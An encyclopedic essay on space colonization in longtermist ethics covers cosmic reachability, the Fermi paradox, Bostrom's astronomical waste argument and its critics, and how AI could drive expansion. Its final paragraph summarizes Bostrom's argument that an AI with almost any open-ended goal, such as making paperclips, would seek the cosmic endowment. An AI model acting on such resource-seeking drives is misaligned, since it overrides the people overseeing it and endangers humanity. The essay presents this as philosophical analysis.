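# Space colonization in longtermist thought and the stakes of AI

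## What space colonization means and how much there would be to settle

Space colonization, or space settlement, is the founding of self-sufficient settlements beyond Earth. Engineers and novelists have speculated about it for generations, but since the early 2000s it has also served as a premise in moral philosophy. Longtermists, who think improving the far future is among the most important moral tasks of the present, often argue that most of a good future would take place around other stars. The philosopher Nick Bostrom based an ethical priority on that idea in 2003. Later writers added that artificial intelligence would carry out the expansion and determine whose values it served. Critics such as the Belgian philosopher Jean-Noël Missa see these ideas as part of technofuturism, an outlook that expects technology to radically remake humanity's future and welcomes the change.

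According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), longtermists increasingly support their view by appeal to existential risk. Bostrom defines an existential risk, as *La Última Frontera de La Filosofía* (2025) reports, as anything that threatens to wipe out intelligent life from Earth or to restrict its potential permanently and drastically. Under the second part of this definition, humanity might suffer an existential catastrophe without anyone dying early if it could have settled space but instead lived comfortably on Earth until the planet became uninhabitable.

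How far humanity could expand depends on the kind of settlement. *Space colonization*, a topic entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good), distinguishes settlement in general from interstellar settlement, which means settlement outside the solar system. Bases on Mars or rotating habitats in orbit would still draw on a single star. Interstellar settlement, if feasible, would raise the upper bound on the number of people who could ever live by many orders of magnitude. Bostrom's figures, given in another EA Forum entry, are about 10¹⁶ people if humanity stays on Earth for the billion years the planet remains habitable, and about 10³⁵ biological humans, or 10⁵⁸ digital minds, if humanity settles other star systems.

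People give two reasons for settling space. A settlement elsewhere would be a refuge if catastrophe struck Earth, and settling many worlds would allow a far larger future than one planet or star could support. The second reason distinguishes longtermists, because someone who cares only about the next few generations can want a refuge but has little reason to want to settle a galaxy.

### The reachable universe

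Under standard cosmology, the region that could be settled has a fairly definite size. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculated it in *The Edges of Our Universe* using little more than school mathematics.

Nothing travels faster than light. In a static universe that would only fix a timetable, since a patient traveler could get anywhere eventually. But the space between clusters of galaxies is stretching, and the stretching is speeding up; in the long run, distances will double about every 12 billion years. A ray of light that leaves Earth today keeps advancing, yet each further stretch takes it longer than the last, because the gap ahead has grown in the meantime. To keep track, cosmologists use a map with the expansion factored out, so that galaxies stay roughly where they are on it. The distance on this map that light can still cover, if it leaves at time *t*, is

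$$r(t)=\int_t^{\infty}\frac{c\,dt'}{a(t')}$$

where *c* is the speed of light and *a* is the size of space relative to today. Because *a* eventually grows exponentially, the integral is finite. Light that leaves now, with all of eternity to travel, gets 16.5 billion light years across the map and no further.

That sphere is the reachable universe (Ord calls it the "affectable" universe). It holds about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. The observable universe extends 46.4 billion light years from us, so more than 95 percent of its galaxies are already permanently out of reach.

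The sphere is also shrinking, by about one light year of radius each year. For a ball of radius 16.5 billion light years, this removes roughly one part in five billion of the volume, or about three galaxies. In some 150 billion years only the Local Group will be left, the 55 galaxies, ours included, that gravity holds together. Ord tabulates what a late start would cost:

| Delay before departure | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
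|---|---|
| 1 year | about 0.00000002% |
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |

Each year of delay would put three galaxies out of reach, but Ord (2020) argues in *The precipice* that only the relative loss matters. A year's delay would reduce what could be settled by one part in five billion, while a better chance of surviving to launch would raise the expected value of all the rest. A year of extra caution would therefore be worthwhile if it improved that chance by a larger fraction than the delay lost.

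Speed matters far more than the date of departure. A ship that averages a tenth of the speed of light gets only a tenth as far as light would. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, the ship can reach only a thousandth of the galaxies, or 20 million instead of 20 billion. A ship slower than about 0.2 percent of light speed may never leave the Milky Way.

All these numbers, including the twenty billion galaxies, rely on the leading model, which assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density. Ord warned that this was not settled science, and it looks less settled now. *Everyone wants something better than ΛCDM* (2025) describes how the DESI collaboration, which measures the distances of galaxies, found evidence at more than three standard deviations that dark energy is changing. *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy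 may be evolving* (Lea 2026) reported in September that a catalog of almost 3,000 exploding stars also suggests this. Even if dark energy is changing, the number of reachable galaxies stays finite as long as the expansion keeps accelerating, and *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea 2026) reported in June that it is. But if the acceleration ever stopped for good, the limit could disappear and any galaxy might be reachable in time. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling 2026) even mentions a remote possibility that the universe will one day collapse, which would limit how long any settlement could last.

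### Energy, time and dust

None of this shows that anyone can make the trip. The difficulties listed on the EA Forum include the energy required, flights that may last longer than a human generation, and high-speed collisions with dust.

*Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) roughly estimates that it would take 10³¹ joules to move ten billion people to another star at a tenth of light speed and brake on arrival, with about a thousand tonnes of ship per person. At humanity's present rate of energy use, about 12 trillion watts, that is about 26 billion years' worth. The Sun gives off the same amount in about seven hours, but we have no means of collecting energy on that scale. A founding party of ten thousand would need only a millionth as much, which is still about 26,000 years of current use. The estimate counts only the motion of the ships and leaves out the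 fuel they would have to carry.

Travel time is another obstacle. At a tenth of light speed, the nearest star is more than forty years away. Galaxies are typically millions of light years apart, so a craft bound for another galaxy would have to drift for millions of years and still be able to stop and build something on arrival. Ord thinks self-repair, redundancy and large numbers of craft might make this possible, but that such journeys would be particularly hard for biological travelers, which is one reason much of this literature assumes automated probes. Going faster shortens the trip, and close to the speed of light time also slows down on board, so travelers age less. But at such speeds the launch energy and the force of each dust impact rise steeply. Even at a tenth of light speed, a grain weighing a thousandth of a gram strikes with the energy of about a hundred kilograms of TNT.

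The few scientists who have examined interstellar settlement appear "optimistic about its long-term feasibility", according to the EA Forum. Their optimism deserves some weight, but not much, because the literature is small and people who think interstellar travel is hopeless seldom write papers about it.

### The silent sky

If the optimists are right, it is puzzling that nobody has found a sign of another civilization. Most estimates of how long a civilization would need to settle a whole galaxy are around ten million years, a small fraction of the Milky Way's age. The physicist Enrico Fermi raised the puzzle with his colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950, when he asked where everybody was. The conflict between the vast number of places where intelligence might have arisen and the apparent emptiness of the sky is called the Fermi paradox.

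According to the EA Forum, if star travel is feasible and nobody has done it, species like ours may tend to die out first. The feasibility of star travel, which makes the future look enormous, would then be evidence that we will not reach that future.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, think this inference mostly fails. Estimates of the number of civilizations usually multiply together best guesses for factors such as how many stars have planets, how often life starts and how long a civilization lasts. To show why this misleads, they take nine factors that could each lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is set to its midpoint of 0.1, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should hold about 100 civilizations, with practically no chance of being empty. When the calculation includes the uncertainty in each factor, the galaxy is empty more than a fifth of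 the time, because a few low factors are enough to make the product very small.

The real uncertainty is much wider, especially about how often life begins. Using their own ranges for each factor, Sandberg and colleagues estimated a 38 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe, before accounting for the lack of any sign of other civilizations. Accounting for that silence raises the chance to between 39 and 85 percent, depending on which observations one counts. It also lowers the middle estimate for how often life arises by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but lowers the one for how long civilizations last by a factor of no more than about 2. The silence therefore mainly suggests that life is rare, and is only very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct. This conclusion depends on how little we know about the origin of life. If biologists narrowed the uncertainty about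 those early steps to less than about seven orders of magnitude, the silence could again become stronger evidence that we will soon go extinct.

Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, modeled the chance that Earth would have received an alien signal since the Space Age began. If planets typically need about 4.5 billion years to produce a spacefaring species, as Earth did, the median chance is under 6 percent. This makes the lack of signals much less surprising, but it does less to explain the lack of alien settlers, who would have had billions of years to arrive.

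Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, reach a gloomier result than the work Ord did three years earlier to help dissolve the paradox. They start from the self-indication assumption, a disputed rule for reasoning about one's own existence, under which we should favor hypotheses with more observers in our situation. We are a young species in an unoccupied part of the universe. There would be more such species if most failed to expand, because those that expand would fill space quickly and leave little room for latecomers like us. The assumption therefore raises the probability that most fail. The paper's calculation divides the prior probability of each possible success rate by that rate, so someone who began evenly split between a 50 percent and a 5 percent chance of reaching the expansion stage should end up ten to one in favor of 5 percent.

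The shift applies to every independent hazard that all such species must face, including extinction. No survey of the sky can undo it. Only a successful launch would, and by then the reassurance would be useless. The same reasoning predicts that the fastest practical spacecraft will be surprisingly slow. Olson and Ord offer this prediction as a test, because if fast craft start to look practical, the pessimism about survival loses its support too. The two papers therefore differ mostly over a rule of probability, the self-indication assumption. The silence by itself is weak evidence about our prospects, and a reader who rejects the assumption, as some philosophers do, has little reason to conclude from the emptiness of space that we are doomed.

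### Rivals

Other civilizations may still exist, but too far away to have reached us. The physicist S. Jay Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, asked what it would mean to see one. His model assumes that the first civilization to reach a galaxy keeps it, and that all civilizations expand at the same top speed.

Suppose astronomers see a rival civilization three billion light years away just setting out, and humanity launches at once. Because the light left long ago, the rival's frontier would already be halfway to us if ships travel at half the speed of light. By Olson's formula, humanity would end up with about 35 percent of the volume it could have had alone. At nine tenths of light speed the figure falls to about 6 percent, because the rival's head start grows with ship speed. In this example, faster ships increase the latecomer's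 territory up to roughly three quarters of light speed and reduce it beyond that. The rival's distance makes surprisingly little difference. Over a wide range of speeds, the effects of a rival just beyond our own supercluster and one eight billion light years away differ by less than a factor of two. Two rivals in different parts of the sky could hem humanity in on every side.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) argue in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that such rivals probably exist, because humanity seems to have appeared early. If evolution has to pass *n* very unlikely steps to produce a species like ours, the chance that it has done so by time *T* grows as *T* to the power *n*. With six steps, their middle estimate, a planet that lasts twice as long has 64 times the chance. Most stars will far outlive the Sun, so unless their planets are nearly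 all barren, almost all civilizations should appear long after today. To explain why we are here already, they propose that "grabby" civilizations expand, visibly change what they occupy and prevent newcomers from arising there, so a species like ours has to appear early, while its region is still empty.

The model has three unknowns. Hanson, an economist, and his coauthors use Earth's history to estimate the number of steps, our own date of arrival to estimate the rate at which grabby civilizations appear, and the fact that we see none to estimate their speed. We would see slow expanders as huge patches in the sky, but fast ones arrive soon after their own light, which leaves little time to see them. On these estimates, grabby civilizations already hold 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume, and our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each would end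 up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, at most about 0.15 percent of Ord's 20 billion.

If that is right, humanity's share is at least several hundred times smaller than the reachable universe suggests, and delay forfeits more than it would if the expansion of space were the only source of loss, though the loss from a single year is still tiny. But the evidence is thin. The model treats our date of arrival, a single data point, as typical, and it assumes that we would have noticed a changed region of sky. An infrared search for galaxies dominated by energy-hungry civilizations found no obvious cases, but, as *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) points out, this does not rule out machines that expand quietly. Sandberg and colleagues' argument would also lead us to expect a sky with no rivals, for the simpler reason that life hardly ever starts.

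Hanson and colleagues also calculate that we should expect at least one other civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in ten thousand civilizations goes on to expand. Anyone who thinks humanity has a decent chance of expanding should therefore expect that no other civilization has ever existed in the Milky Way.

How much would be lost if humans went extinct also depends on whether there are rivals further out. If there are none, and none ever arise, 20 billion galaxies will stay empty unless someone sets out from Earth. If there are rivals, they would take over most of what we failed to reach, and the size of the loss would depend on whether they did anything worthwhile with it.

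## Bostrom's argument from astronomical waste

As far as anyone knows, almost all starlight falls on nothing alive. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued that this is a moral loss, because an advanced civilization could use the energy to support people with good lives. His argument has four premises:

1. With mature technology, humanity could settle other star systems and support an enormous number of people whose lives are worth living.
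2. Other things equal, an outcome is better the more such lives it contains.
3. Each year of delay before settlement forfeits some of these lives, and extinction forfeits all of them.
4. Extinction forfeits far more than any delay we could cause or prevent, because galaxies last for billions of years and our choices can shift the start by only years or decades.

Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants the greatest sum of well-being should put lowering existential risk ahead of speeding up technology.

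Bostrom was writing for total utilitarians, who judge outcomes by that sum, but he thought many others should agree. Someone who values friendship or beauty more than pleasure can accept the premises, as long as they count each additional good life about as much as the last and do not discount it for coming later. Bostrom thought the argument could survive some discounting of later lives, but it cannot survive much. At one percent a year, a life ten thousand years from now counts for about 10⁻⁴³ of a life today, which is small enough to offset even the largest population in his paper.

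### Counting the lives

The Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković had published a similar calculation in 2002. The fuller version, *Forecast for the Next Eon*, describes an imaginary civilization whose astronomers believe the universe can support life forever, so nobody is in a hurry to settle it. Then they discover that cosmic expansion is accelerating, which means that time and energy are limited and settlement is urgent. Ćirković thought humanity was in the middle of such a discovery.

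To estimate the loss from delay, he took the light that the stars of our supercluster give off in a century and calculated how much computing a civilization could do with a tenth of it. The result was about 5 × 10⁶⁹ bits. He divided this by 10²³ bits, the physicist Freeman Dyson's estimate of the complexity of one human being, and got 5 × 10⁴⁶ lifetimes lost per century of delay.

Bostrom objected that no known technology comes close to using energy that efficiently. He instead started from the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, and made one estimate for biological people and another for minds simulated on computers.

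| | Biological people | Simulated minds |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| People per star | 10¹⁰ | 10⁴² operations a second ÷ 10¹⁷ per brain = 10²⁵ |
| People alive at once | 10²³ | 10³⁸ |
| Seconds in a life of one century | 3.2 × 10⁹ | 3.2 × 10⁹ |
| Lives forfeited per second of delay | about 3 × 10¹³ | about 3 × 10²⁸ |

Bostrom gives the first result as more than ten trillion lives lost per second of delay and rounds the second result up to 10²⁹. A delay loses this many lives only if the end date stays fixed. If the stars burn out at the same time whatever we do, starting one second later means one second less of full occupation.

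The inputs are rough. The figure for a star's computing power comes from an unpublished manuscript, and the second column also assumes that a simulated brain would be conscious. The biological estimate is more robust. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney uses twenty times as many stars in the supercluster but only 300 million people around each, which gives a similar total.

### From speed to safety

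Bostrom concluded that we should not hurry to settle space, even with trillions of lives at stake every second, because never starting would lose more than delay would. Ord later applied the same comparison to galaxies. Ćirković, by contrast, warned against being too cautious about settlement.

Let *T* be the number of years the opportunity lasts, *d* the delay in years, and *P* the probability that humanity survives to use it. The expected value of the future is then proportional to

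$$P\left(1-\frac{d}{T}\right)$$

If *T* is a billion years, a delay of ten million years uses up one percent of the opportunity. Raising *P* from 99 to 100 percent would exactly make up for it. One percentage point is worth more when survival is less certain, so raising *P* from 50 to 51 percent would justify a delay of almost twenty million years. This is why Bostrom says that a single percentage point is worth "over 10 million years".

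Delays that anyone can influence are much shorter. A ten-year delay would forfeit about 10³⁷ simulated lives, but raising the chance of survival by one in a hundred million would make up for it. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry estimates that a decade's delay loses perhaps a billionth of all attainable value, a million times less than the expected loss from a 0.1 percent risk of existential catastrophe.

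The argument therefore gives little reason to build starships soon, but it does not support slow progress for its own sake either. Bostrom's reasoning would support faster progress if that made extinction less likely, for instance by shortening a dangerous period.

The phrase "astronomical waste" has since changed meaning. Bostrom used it for the value lost by delaying space colonization. This loss is already happening and nobody can stop it soon, but he thought it should hardly affect what we do. According to the EA Forum's entry on the phrase, people who cite it in support of longtermism usually mean the value that would be lost if we never expanded into space or did so badly. The researcher Carl Shulman, for example, wrote of the expected astronomical waste if an asteroid wiped out humanity. The entry suggests using "astronomical stakes" for this second meaning.

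### People who never exist

On the person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. If so, failing to create happy people is not a loss, and the second premise is false.

Bostrom considered this view in 2003. He reasoned that if nobody then alive would live to see the settlement of space, the roughly six billion people on Earth would lose an average of 40 years each to extinction. Losing those 240 billion years of life would be a catastrophe comparable in scale to world poverty and disease, but not vastly larger.

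He then suggested that some living people might benefit from settlement after all, because medicine might become able to stop aging. He argued that forecasts of new technology are so unreliable that nobody should put the chance of this below about one percent. If those people could enjoy billions of years of enhanced life, even a one percent chance would be worth an astronomical amount to them. But they would have to live long enough to benefit, so speed would matter as well as safety. A total utilitarian should always choose safety when the two conflict, while someone with the person-affecting view has to weigh the risk of extinction against deaths from old age.

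Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out this trade-off for AI far more capable than humans. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average without it, and that with it medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the AI kills everyone with probability *x*, launching it at once raises life expectancy when

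$$(1-x)\times 1400>40$$

This holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. That limit depends heavily on how many years of life the promised medicine would add. If the AI added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom also models waiting while the technology becomes safer. By his formula, if the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months when the initial risk is 20 percent and about nine years when it is 50 percent. He advises developing the capability quickly and then being ready to pause before deploying it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth."

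The change of moral view greatly shortens the delay worth accepting to reduce risk. In the 2003 argument, cutting risk by one percentage point is worth waiting more than ten million years. In the 2026 model, with a starting risk of 20 percent, it is worth waiting about six months. Bostrom has not withdrawn the earlier result. He cites it in the new paper and leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work. The mathematician Olle Häggström was unpersuaded by this restriction. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the position "abhorrent" in present circumstances and treats the paper as a case for accelerating AI.

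The person-affecting view removes most of the astronomical value, but a strict version has its own problem. Bostrom points out that almost anything we do changes who meets whom and which children they have. If we bury toxic waste that leaks in three centuries, most of the people it poisons would never have existed if we had chosen otherwise. On the strict view, we have no reason to care about the leak as long as their lives are worth living. Many people who feel no duty to fill the galaxy would still find this hard to accept.

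### The Repugnant Conclusion

Other critics accept that extra happy lives have value but reject the consequences of adding up that value. The philosopher Derek Parfit showed that if the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being, then for any population of very happy people, there is a better one in which everyone's life is barely worth living. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, ten billion people with a well-being of 100 each have a total of one trillion, while twenty trillion people with a well-being of 0.1 each have a total of two trillion, so the second population counts as better.

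Brad Tabas argued in the French journal *Terrain* that advocates of space settlement embrace the repugnant conclusion. According to Tabas, in *[To] the last [be] human*, the number of possible future people is so large that the advocates' case would hold even if everyone in the future lived "the worst lives imaginable". He mainly criticizes the philosopher William MacAskill, a prominent longtermist who has written that the conclusion is less repugnant than it first seems. Tabas also complains that these writers dwell on how many people there could be and seldom ask whether anyone would want to live as an uploaded mind in a swarm of tiny machines.

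Tabas overstates Parfit's point. A life barely worth living adds a little to total welfare, but the worst life imaginable subtracts from it, so utilitarians would have reason not to colonize a galaxy if it would be filled with such lives. Bostrom's argument also does not require the Repugnant Conclusion. He compares a great many good lives with no lives at all, so someone who refuses to trade quality for quantity can still prefer the good lives.

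The charge is harder to answer when it concerns sacrifice. Tabas notes that the same arithmetic could justify miserable lives for us and our immediate descendants if that made the larger future possible. Total utilitarianism does imply this when the sacrifice would work, because no loss on one planet compares with 10³⁸ people alive at once. A longtermist who finds this unacceptable needs some limit on what we may demand of people alive now. Bostrom left open whether moral views with such non-utilitarian elements would lead to his conclusion.

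### The odds of lasting

Even if the future would be enormously valuable, we may be unable to affect it in a way that lasts. Tarsney tested this by comparing a million dollars spent on a public health program, which gives people a total of about 10,000 extra years of healthy life, with a million dollars spent on reducing existential risk. Tarsney assumes that all of humanity, working on nothing else for a thousand years, could raise the chance of surviving those years by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labor, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

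The clock in his model starts a thousand years from now, when settlement begins and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. The expected value of the money spent on reducing risk is

$$p\int_0^{t_f}\bigl(v_e+v_s\,n(st)\bigr)e^{-rt}\,dt$$

Here *p* is the extra chance of survival, *v_e* is the yearly value of life on Earth, *v_s* is the yearly value of life around each settled star, and *t_f* is the time when the last stars burn out. The number of stars within reach, *n*, grows with the cube of time as settlement spreads outward.

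The last factor shrinks the value of later years, because each year there is a chance *r* of an event that makes our earlier effort irrelevant. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilization we saved, or a new species could have replaced us if we had died out. The table gives the value of reducing risk as a multiple of the health program's value.

| Yearly chance of such an event | With interstellar settlement | Without it |
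|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1 million | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion | 1.2 |

Reducing risk is the better option if these events happen less often than about once in 7,400 years with space settlement, or about once in 83 million years if humanity stays on Earth. Cubic growth also makes the result very sensitive to *r*. Over part of the range, making the events ten times rarer raises the value ten thousandfold.

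Space settlement makes a great difference to the case for longtermism, at least on Tarsney's deliberately unfavorable assumptions, but it matters less on more generous ones. Suppose a million dollars raised our chance of survival by one in ten billion, and the solar system eventually supported a hundred times the value Earth does now. Reducing risk would then be the better choice without any settlement beyond the solar system, even if such an event happened every 170 years or so.

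Tarsney also considers a scenario in which stars power simulated minds, and each star supports about 10¹⁵ times as much value as in his ordinary settlement scenario. Giving this scenario even a one in a million chance multiplies the expected value of the settled stars by about a billion. The case for longtermism then looks very strong, but it may depend on small probabilities of gigantic payoffs. Philosophers call a willingness to base every decision on such probabilities fanaticism, and many think it is a mistake.

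The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that longtermists undermine their own case when they call the present very dangerous. If every century has the same value and carries a 20 percent risk of extinction, the expected future is worth only four centuries. Removing this century's risk entirely would add a 20 percent chance of enjoying this century and the four expected after it, which is worth one century. The gain is the same at any constant level of risk, because a lower risk makes the expected future longer but leaves less risk to remove.

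Growth in value increases the gain from reducing risk, but continuing risk still limits it. Thorstad calculates that if value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century when the risk is 20 percent per century, and about 50,000 times as much when it is 0.2 percent. With Tarsney's cubic growth, the same calculation gives about 60 times at 20 percent and 75 million times at 0.2 percent. So even a civilization spreading through space would have a modest expected value if it kept facing a one in five chance of extinction every century. That risk is also about sixteen times the highest level at which reducing risk is the better choice in Tarsney's main example.

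Anyone who believes both that risk is high now and that reducing it has astronomical value has to think that the danger will soon pass. Sagan called such a temporary period of danger the time of perils. If it lasts two centuries at 20 percent risk per century, and the risk then falls to 0.1 percent per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 times as much as the present century. If it lasts fifty centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth as much as the present century, because we would probably not survive the period anyway.

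Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. Some longtermists expect humanity to become wiser, but he finds no detailed account of how wisdom could reduce risk so much. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that most of the risk comes from new technology, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, a system for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push them toward it.

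Settlement might itself end the time of perils. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* objects that 10²⁰ people should be harder to wipe out than 10¹⁰, and that assuming constant risk makes eventual extinction certain from the start. If ten settlements each had an independent 20 percent chance of destruction in a century, all ten would perish in the same century only about once in ten million centuries. But the dangers may not be independent. Tarsney points out that distance protects against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but much less against engineered diseases or hostile AI, which could spread between settlements. Thorstad's objection is therefore strong against anyone who simply assumes that risk will fall, but weaker against someone who gives falling risk a reasonable probability, since the worlds where it does fall contain most of the expected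 value.

### Whether the lives would be good

Bostrom assumed that future lives would be worth living, which he called a weak, or undemanding, assumption. People commonly think that lives today are worth living, and he argued that a civilization able to settle a supercluster could probably provide at least minimally good conditions. This shows that good lives would be possible, but not that whoever controlled the settlements would choose to provide them.

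If the average life were bad, the losses in the argument would become gains, and each second of delay would prevent trillions of bad lives. Animals make this possibility more serious. Bostrom's population estimates leave them out, as do Tarsney's calculations, though Tarsney says that one could argue for an adjustment in either direction. Settlers might bring ecosystems or farms with a thousand animals for every human. The total would then be negative if each animal's life were more than a thousandth as bad as a human life was good. Nobody knows how to make such comparisons precisely, or whether settlers would bring animals at all.

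Distance could also make cruelty hard to stop. The *Our research* page of Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes work by Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor on self-governing settlements. No central authority could punish a settlement millions of light years away, so one rogue star system could create suffering on an astronomical scale. Delaney and Taylor propose that every departing probe carry an AI able to enforce a few universal rules, but they acknowledge that this could cause lock-in, in which one set of values or rulers becomes almost impossible to displace.

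A future can also avoid great suffering and still fall far short of what was possible. MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* (Forethought, 2025) is about improving the futures in which humanity survives, as a complement to preventing extinction. Improving these futures could matter more than preventing extinction. Suppose, for example, that humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving, and a typical surviving civilization achieves 20 percent of the value it could. The expected result is 16 percent of what was possible. Removing all risk of extinction would raise this to 20 percent, while doubling the value of the surviving futures would raise it to 32 percent.

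Bostrom's definition of existential risk already covers drastic and permanent shortfalls. But ensuring survival and improving the future can call for different work. Preventing a pandemic helps humanity survive whatever its values are, whereas making the future better may require changing those values or the institutions that act on them. Such changes also have to last. Tarsney says his model applies to them as much as to survival, so a moral improvement that later generations undo within a few centuries will have little effect on the settlement of galaxies over millions of years.

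## How AI became the means of expansion and its deciding moment

Bostrom's 2003 argument assumed only that humanity would eventually develop mature technology, with or without AI. Later writers added two claims. The first is that AI makes settlement feasible soon, because machines can replace crews and speed up research and industry. The second is that AI will determine who does the settling. A reader can accept either claim without the other. If robots needed ten thousand years to reach the stars, AI would still be the means of expansion, but events this century would not necessarily determine whose values the robots carried.

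### A planet, a swarm and a launcher

The most detailed plan for settling the reachable universe is in *Eternity in six hours*, by the Oxford researchers Armstrong and Sandberg (2013). They used exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows, whether or not anyone can build it yet. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature, and that machines will be able to do any task that people can. So machines could copy themselves, as living things do, and with enough automation, a shortage of workers would not limit the size of a project. They expected AI and self-copying machines to be plausible within a few millennia.

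Their project starts on Mercury with one square kilometer of solar panels. The panels power machines that mine the planet and throw the material into space, where factories turn it into thin mirrors that orbit the Sun. The mirrors beam energy back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. Engineers call such a cloud of collectors a Dyson swarm, after Freeman Dyson.

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes usable energy, that a tenth of this energy goes into lifting material, that half of Mercury is suitable for collectors, and that each batch of material takes five years to process and put in orbit. Under these assumptions, the first square kilometer of collectors would, in five years, power the lifting of enough material to make more than 600 square kilometers of new ones. Repeating that multiplication about six times would produce enough collectors to surround the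 Sun. They calculate that Mercury would be gone in 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four.

The exact figures matter little as long as the growth continues, because a few more rounds would make up for a poor start. The collectors' area has to double about every seven months for three decades, without human labor or a shortage of any essential material. Nobody has yet built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock.

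The swarm then powers the launch of self-replicating probes, uncrewed spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local material and send them onward. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the part that lands, including its AI and arms, weighs 30 grams. They compare it to an acorn, which can weigh a gram and builds a tree that makes more acorns. Their upper limit is a 1980 design by the engineer Robert Freitas, which would weigh 500 tonnes and take 500 years to copy itself.

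A launcher near the Sun, such as a very long electromagnetic gun, would supply the speed, but each probe has to carry what it needs to stop. A rocket with exhaust speed *u* can cancel a speed *v* if

$$\frac{v}{c}=\tanh\left(\frac{u}{c}\,\ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}\right)$$

where *m₀* is the mass at launch and *m₁* the mass that arrives. The exhaust of their fission rocket travels at about 4 percent of light speed. To stop 30 grams from half the speed of light, it has to start out weighing 31 tonnes, a million times as much.

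| Braking method | Cruising speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies targeted | Time to gather launch energy | Same, with a 500-tonne payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
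| None (cosmic expansion slows the probe) | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The six hours in the title are based on the fusion rocket, whose launches need about 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules. The figure excludes the decades spent building the swarm and the billions of years in flight.

Armstrong and Sandberg name rocket efficiency and dust as the weakest parts of the design. By their formula, a fission rocket that turned half as much of its fuel into energy would have to weigh about 9,500 tonnes at launch. They estimate that about 31 probes travelling at 99 percent of light speed must set out for the most distant galaxies for one to survive the dust, and they round this up to 40. Ten times as many dangerous grains would raise the 31 to more than 700 trillion. Probes might then be unable to leave our group of galaxies without better shielding.

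The heavy payload is less of a problem for the longtermist argument. By Ord's figures, spending 11,400 years gathering energy would lose only about 0.0002 percent of the reachable galaxies.

Once a probe is coasting, reaching a distant galaxy takes hardly more energy than reaching a near one. Armstrong and Sandberg would therefore send probes straight to their targets, with two or three rounds of copying being enough to reach every star. With so few rounds, the original instructions have little opportunity to change, which would give whoever wrote them great influence.

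### From millennia to decades

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could bring much of this forward. Once AI can do the work of human researchers, research can grow as fast as AI does. They estimate that a thousandfold increase in research effort would produce a century of technological progress in a decade, and they raise the figure to ten-thousandfold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. They expect AI's research capability to grow at least ten-billion-fold in the ten years after it matches that of humans.

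Industry could then grow much faster as well. Today a country that keeps adding machines eventually runs short of people to work with them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if robots could mine, build factories and assemble more robots, output might double every few years or even every few months. They point out that fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week.

A complete Dyson swarm would supply about ten trillion times the energy humanity now uses. Reaching that level would take 43 doublings. In one example, automated factories copy themselves in two years and spend three quarters of their capacity doing so, which doubles industry about every two and a half years. At that pace, building the swarm would take 108 years. If industry doubled every six months, it would take 22 years.

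The estimate for research assumes that extra thinking can partly replace experiments. Where it cannot, a billion more AI researchers would not help much. For example, nobody can run a million-year test to find out whether an intergalactic probe would keep working that long. AI could therefore make a solar swarm possible centuries early and still leave us unsure whether a probe would survive the trip to another galaxy.

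### Whose values fill the galaxies

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called the matter and energy that a civilization from Earth could eventually use its "cosmic endowment". He argued that an AI with almost any open-ended goal would seek these resources. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips could make more of them with more metal and energy, so it would have a reason to send probes into space.

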